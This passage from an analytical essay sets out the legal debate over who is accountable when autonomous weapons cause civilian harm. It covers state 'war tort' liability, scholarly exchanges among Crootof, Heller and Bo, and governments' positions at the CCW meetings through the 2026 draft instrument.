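Crootof agrees with Human Rights Watch that nobody will be criminally liable for some grave harms. She sets aside what she calls the easy cases, in which someone intentionally or recklessly used the weapon to commit a crime. In her hard case, a patrolling naval weapon torpedoes a cruise ship even though everyone involved took proper care. She thinks such disasters are bound to happen eventually, because complex systems with tightly linked parts produce accidents even in well-run industries, and in war an enemy is also trying to make the systems fail.

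She does not think requiring meaningful human control would solve the problem. A trained operator with good information and a well-tested weapon might make a sensible decision, and the weapon might still do something terrible. Investigators could then identify the person in charge, but a court could not convict that person. This is a problem for the argument that autonomous weapons should be banned because of the gap, since the weapons that remained legal could also kill civilians without anyone committing a crime.

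She proposes holding the state liable for a "war tort", by analogy with civil wrongs in domestic law. She defines it as a serious violation of IHL that gives rise to state responsibility. In her view, the weapon's actions count as those of the state that fields it, whether the weapon resembles a tool or a soldier. That state would owe full reparation, usually in money.

Crootof would make this liability strict, so that victims would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. Finding the careless person among the designers, manufacturers and users of such a weapon would be nearly impossible. Strict liability would also affect how often states use the weapon, because an army would pay for each violation and so would have to consider whether the mission was worth the risk. Under a negligence rule, an army that took every reasonable care would pay nothing, even if it had no good reason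 to use the weapon near a road. A state facing strict liability could still defend itself by proving that the victim had knowingly assumed an unreasonable risk.

The case of Iran Air Flight 655 shows that a claim by a state can succeed where a private suit fails. The victims' families lost in the American courts, but Iran also took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction, then agreed in 1996 to pay the families $61.8 million. It never admitted fault, and the navy never publicly punished anyone. Crootof notes that the United States had offered compensation soon after the attack, and infers that it resisted moral blame rather than payment. The United States also paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. A separate legal category for wrongs that are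 not crimes might make governments more willing to accept responsibility.

Victims would also need somewhere to bring a claim. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved consent, and in 2016 only 72 of the 193 UN members accepted its jurisdiction in advance. China, France, Russia and the United States did not. Crootof therefore suggests a treaty that could set up a special tribunal, with independent officials who could sue on behalf of victims, so that the bus families would not depend on their own government's willingness to act.

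The proposal only partly meets the demand that someone be punished. Crootof replies that in the hard case nobody did anything that deserves condemnation, and that punishing someone anyway would undermine the moral authority of international criminal law. Her answer on deterrence is reasonable, since states decide how many of these weapons to buy and where to use them. She hopes states will accept the scheme because it carries less disgrace than a criminal charge, but Human Rights Watch objects to paying victims without condemning anyone. A wealthy state might also treat the payments as a running cost of war.

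A more technical problem is that a war tort still requires a violation of IHL. McDougall sees no special difficulty in holding states responsible for autonomous weapons, because state responsibility does not depend on intent. Bo and colleagues are less confident. They accept that any breach by a state's agents could in theory make the state responsible, but find that states disagree about what IHL requires of the people who develop and use the weapons, and that it can be hard to establish whether an unintended harmful incident is a breach. If destroying the bus was a reasonable mistake, the state may owe nothing, and strict liability would not help the families. The law professor Michael Reisman proposes that states compensate civilians whether or not the attack was lawful, which would cover the families.

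Responsibility may also be hard to prove. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that, with so many parties involved in a weapon, no single one can definitively bear responsibility. Crootof had already answered a similar point about criminal trials, observing that courts regularly sort out who did what. Bo and colleagues think the difficulty also arises with state responsibility, because several agents may each have committed part of a breach at different stages of a weapon's development and use. Investigators may be unable to reconstruct why the software chose a target, although the weapon may keep digital logs that help them trace a decision to particular people. The SIPRI study recommends that states identify technical features that would make tracing harder, and spell out what knowledge and care they expect from each person involved.

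### Where the two sides part

The disagreement is partly about what "accountability" means. McDougall uses the word only for the criminal responsibility of individuals, as Human Rights Watch largely does, while Crootof considers a state to have been held accountable if it pays for the harm. McDougall still rejects the argument that an accountability gap justifies a ban. She argues that governments can amend criminal law if they want more convictions, so they should first decide whether the weapons are acceptable and then adapt criminal law to that decision.

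The two sides also have different machines in mind. Some writers mean weapons that navies already use, such as the Phalanx gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and others mean machines that learn. The more predictable a weapon is, the easier it is to say that the commander knew what would happen. Launching a wildly unpredictable weapon near civilians looks reckless. The hard case is a weapon that nearly always works and then fails in a way that nobody anticipated. Crootof denies that a general awareness of such failures puts a commander on notice, since commanders also know that any human soldier might commit a crime. Better testing would therefore make unlawful killings rarer, but the remaining ones would be harder to blame on anyone. Dunlap wants armies to show before deployment that a weapon can consistently operate lawfully, but he admits that this will be difficult for systems that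 learn.

Kevin Jon Heller, a specialist in international criminal law, doubts that the gap is new. A soldier who attacks a vehicle because he mistakes it for an enemy tank commits no war crime, and neither does the operator of a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions. In a 2023 article, which Bo discusses at length, Heller argued that the gap created by autonomous weapons is worrying only if it is larger than the one that exists with human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller because he thinks the machines will misidentify fewer targets.

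Bo agrees that the law already lets many mistakes go unpunished, but does not accept that it has to. She also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison, because there are no good statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets, and a weapon's accuracy in tests may not carry over to a new battlefield. She adds that people and machines also make errors together, and cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as targets for bombing. One source said he spent about twenty seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. A person approves each attack, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, but it is hard to say whether a wrongful death would be a human or a machine error. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) answers Bo and other critics, and doubts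 that the two sides will ever agree about what the weapons could achieve.

Heller's comparison works well for the bus, because a human gunner who made the same mistake would not be guilty of attacking civilians either. It is weaker for another of Crootof's examples, in which a ground robot built to protect troops enters a remote village and kills every man, woman and child it meets. A court could convict human soldiers of murder for this, since they could hardly do it by honest mistake, but if the robot did it with no earlier sign of danger, there might be nobody to convict.

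## What states said and agreed about responsibility

Governments in Geneva disagreed over the same question as the lawyers, but few delegates said which kind of responsibility they meant, and many only asked questions. Wareham compiled the fullest accounts of the three informal meetings for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, using posted statements and notes by campaign members. The Campaign wanted a ban, so a government's own text is the better source where one exists.

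### States that saw a gap

Norway raised the problem at all three meetings. In its opening statement, *CCW Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014), it excluded the highly automatic weapons already in use, arguing that tight limits of time and place keep them under meaningful human control. It was concerned with weapons that search for, identify and attack targets without an operator intervening. Because humans would play so small a part in operating these weapons, Norway could foresee situations "in which no one could be held responsible" for violations of international law. It called this a "potential accountability gap" and warned that international crimes would become harder to deter.

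According to Wareham, Norway added in 2015 that it was critical to ensure both individual and state responsibility. If Norway meant "no one" to include states, its claim went further than that of Human Rights Watch, which accepts that the state using the weapon would be answerable. The 2014 statement explains why robots and their operators might escape responsibility, but it gives no reason why the state would. Norway also did not conclude that the weapons had to be banned, and it was not among the 14 supporters of a pre-emptive ban that the Campaign counted by the end of the 2016 meeting.

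The Holy See and Pakistan, which both supported a ban, spoke of an "accountability vacuum" in 2014. Each raised this as one objection among several. Pakistan also thought it unethical to let machines make life-and-death decisions, and expected the weapons to make going to war easier. In 2015 the Holy See listed "deresponsabilization" among the risks of removing weapons from effective human control, and considered those risks serious enough to justify a prohibition.

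Cuba, another supporter of a ban, asked in 2015 how one could establish legal responsibility through the International Criminal Court or some other mechanism. That court usually requires proof of intent and knowledge, and a commander who took proper care would lack both.

Belarus thought a legal framework was missing. Its delegate said in 2015 that without one, people would not know whom to turn to, and gave the example of a pensioner who puts her cat in the microwave. Wareham does not explain the comparison, but it probably alludes to an urban legend in which the owner of a microwaved pet sues the manufacturer for failing to warn her. If so, Belarus was thinking more about product liability, or users who do not understand their machines, than about war crimes.

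Sierra Leone asked in 2014 whether the designer, the developer or the country would answer for a malfunction. In 2016, China asked how to ensure responsibility for faulty systems if programmers are responsible for their products. Brazil said in 2014 that it would be difficult to ensure criminal accountability, and in 2016 that the first Additional Protocol seems to have been written with human actions in mind. South Africa made a weaker claim in 2014, that the weapons would make it "more difficult to attribute responsibility". Argentina feared in 2016 that armed forces would misuse weapons that lacked human control, especially if there was no accountability.

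In 2015 Greece raised a different concern, asking whether anyone could trace an attack back to the perpetrator. If nobody knows whose weapon carried out the attack, both a claim against the state and a prosecution fail. According to Wareham, New Zealand asked in 2016 whether states had the technical knowledge to tell whether a breach of IHL had occurred. These are problems of evidence, and a rule about who is responsible would not solve them.

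### States that relied on the chain of command

The United Kingdom saw no accountability gap. In 2014 it said that the weapons would not exist in "a legal vacuum". In 2015 it described its accountability chain and the role of command responsibility, and saw "no reason to believe" that international humanitarian law could not cope with more automation. Acheson reports that in 2016 the UK considered accountability to be the same for these weapons as for any others, and suggested that the commander who deployed the weapon would be responsible for what it did. In Wareham's account of the same session, the UK placed responsibility on the person operating the weapon, from whom it "flows up" to more senior officers.

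The British definition of the weapons makes this less reassuring. The UK reserved the term for a machine that could understand a commander's intent and decide how to achieve it without human oversight, with possibly unpredictable results. It wanted to keep existing highly automated weapons out of the discussion, and had said in 2015 that the machines it was defining might never exist. It is fairly natural to hold someone responsible for a simpler weapon if they chose its settings. But a commander using the machine the UK described would answer for unpredictable decisions that nobody supervised, which is the situation that worried Norway.

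Israel told the 2015 meeting that the machines would not make decisions of their own but "will operate as designed and programmed by humans". It said the humans who develop and employ them are responsible for doing so in a way that ensures compliance with IHL. Israel (2016) discussed accountability again and considered it safe to assume that human judgment would be "an integral part" of the process.

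Israel used "responsible" to mean having a duty. In the accountability gap argument, the word means that someone can be held to account after something goes wrong. The commander in the bus case may have had a duty to use the weapon lawfully and done everything reasonable to fulfil it. Israel's position is therefore compatible with a gap in criminal responsibility.

The United States preferred to talk about human judgment, citing a 2012 Defense Department directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2014 it described weapons as tools and said humans remained responsible for deciding when and where to deploy them. It could also foresee someone using an autonomous weapon in a way that amounted to a criminal attack. In 2015 it objected that people might read "meaningful human control" too narrowly, because humans also exercise judgment when they develop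 and acquire a weapon. The U.S. Delegation's *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015) adds that any use must comply with applicable law, which for policing and border control includes human rights law.

Exercising judgment at every stage should make mistakes rarer, but it also divides the responsibility for those that remain. Engineers, testers, procurement officials and the commander would each have made some decision about the software that attacked the bus, and quite possibly none of those decisions was bad enough to be a crime.

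At the 2014 meeting, Thilo Marauhn, a German law professor, offered a legal basis for relying on the chain of command. He considered the launch of the attack the decisive moment for establishing responsibility, and said the law would still apply to both the programmer and the commander. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a member of the Campaign, replied that the launch is not the final decision if the machine has yet to choose its target. Australia asked about command responsibility when an existing guided weapon behaves unexpectedly and misses. Heller later used a similar case against the critics.

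### States in between

France accepted that IHL applied but thought more work was needed on how to enforce it. In 2015 it urged delegates to examine "the accountability chain and criminal law", because for IHL to be applied "there needs to be criminal law behind it", as Wareham quotes its delegate. Few statements came closer to the legal problem, since not every breach of IHL is a crime. In 2016 France said that an autonomous weapon would not be entirely predictable. This unpredictability would make it hard to prove what a commander knew. France still thought it was premature to discuss a preventive ban.

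Poland gave the 2015 meeting what it called a "military perspective on accountability". It stressed that human beings must remain accountable for the use of autonomous weapons' crucial functions. It considered meaningful human control a useful framework for further discussion, without prejudging the outcome. Sweden said in 2014 that states are responsible for the use of the weapons. In 2015 it said that accountability must always remain with humans, who must also continue to make the targeting decisions.

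One of Sweden's two demands in 2015, that a human make each targeting decision, would prevent an army from using the weapon in the bus example at all. Humans would still make mistakes, but courts already deal with mistakes of that kind. The other demand alone, that an army name an accountable officer, would let the army keep using the weapon, and a prosecutor would still have to prove the same intent or knowledge.

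### From the chairs' reports to a formal group

Simon-Michel's report on the 2014 meeting treated the gap as an open question. As Wareham summarises it, some delegates asked whether the weapons would create an accountability gap for states and individuals, and whether anyone could establish responsibility for violations. The report also noted the reply that the commander or operator would be the one who decided to use force. Ambassador Yvette Stevens of Sierra Leone, who chaired one of the legal sessions, seems to have assumed that the gap exists. In Wareham's paraphrase, her oral summary mentioned the need for "remedies for the accountability gap".

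Biontino wrote longer reports on the next two meetings, but the recommendations of April 2016 carried more weight because states agreed to them by consensus, after the chair had produced four drafts. States agreed that the review conference "may decide to establish" a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a formal body that would work on a definition and consider how international law applied to the weapons. They also affirmed the "critical importance" of views on "appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force. This phrase does not specify who must be involved or at what point. Biontino called it a "rapprochement" between meaningful human control and appropriate human judgment.

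Russia still thought more formal discussions were premature. Just Security (2016), a legal website outside the Campaign, reported that accountability was one of four issues that were as unresolved as they had been in 2014.

In December 2016 the review conference set up the GGE to meet for ten days the following year, as the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records. At its first meeting, in November 2017, the group concluded that responsibility for deploying any new weapon in armed conflict remains with states, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*. This partly answered Norway's concern about states, but it did not settle whether any individual could be prosecuted.

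After the group held two more sessions in 2018, Israel's *CCW GGE on Emerging Technologies* counted accountability for violations of IHL among the group's shared understandings. States still disagreed about the type and level of human judgment that the weapons required.

### The guiding principles of 2019

In 2019 the parties to the CCW adopted eleven guiding principles, which are not legally binding. Principle (b) requires humans to retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Principle (d) calls for states to ensure accountability under applicable international law when they develop, deploy and use new weapons, including by operating them within a responsible chain of human command and control.

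Under principle (b), a commander cannot avoid responsibility by saying that the weapon made the decision. Human Rights Watch agrees that a machine cannot answer for a crime, but sees that as the start of the problem. In the bus case, nobody had the intent, and declaring that humans remain responsible does not change that.

Principle (d) is circular on the point in dispute because it relies on applicable law, which critics say is what leaves the gap. Docherty (2016), in *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, had reminded delegates that existing law also gives victims a right to a remedy, but the guiding principles contain nothing on how victims would obtain one.

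The chain of command would still help investigators find out who launched the weapon and who had seen its test results, which would make it harder for a reckless officer to avoid blame. But it would not make a careful officer guilty, and the principles do not say what should happen if everyone in the chain acted properly.

One could also read principle (b) as a limit on which weapons an army may use. If humans must retain responsibility for decisions, perhaps no army should deploy a weapon if nobody could be held responsible for its attacks. A government with Norway's concerns could read it that way, while the UK could read it as a description of what its commanders already do. The CCW works by consensus, so it tends to produce wording that both sides can accept, and both could accept this principle without settling their disagreement.

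### The draft instrument

From 2024 to 2026 the GGE worked on a draft text for an instrument, including provisions on responsibility. The British position had changed little since 2016. In 2023 the United Kingdom told the group that armed forces discharge responsibility through the chain of command, and that their orders, directives and standard operating procedures set out the measures for accountability. It offered these as good practices that might help other states. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a report by the UN Secretary-General, summarised governments' submissions. In its submission, the United Kingdom said that once a system is deployed, accountability lies with the trained operators who use it and in the decisions of commanders at every level.

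Unlike the guiding principles, military orders tell a particular officer what to do. If the commander ignored written army procedures that required checking the road for civilian traffic, national military law might allow punishment for disobedience, even if the attack on the bus was not a war crime. But each army writes its own procedures, and they do not help the families if the commander followed all of them.

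Israel argued in 2024 that states should distinguish the primary rules of IHL, such as prohibitions on weapons and rules on targeting, from matters like control, responsibility and predictability, which "are not by themselves primary IHL rules". Legal responsibility does usually follow from breaking some other rule, which suggests why a general statement about responsibility may change very little. However, Israel's distinction isn't an argument against making new rules.

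The group was due to report to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026, and its mandate left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. A binding treaty could require its parties to make reckless deployment a crime, or to compensate victims without proof of fault. A political declaration could recommend the same measures, but no court could convict a commander on the basis of a recommendation. Even a treaty would not narrow the gap in criminal responsibility if it only repeated the guiding principles, because prosecutors would still have to prove the same mental states for the same offences.
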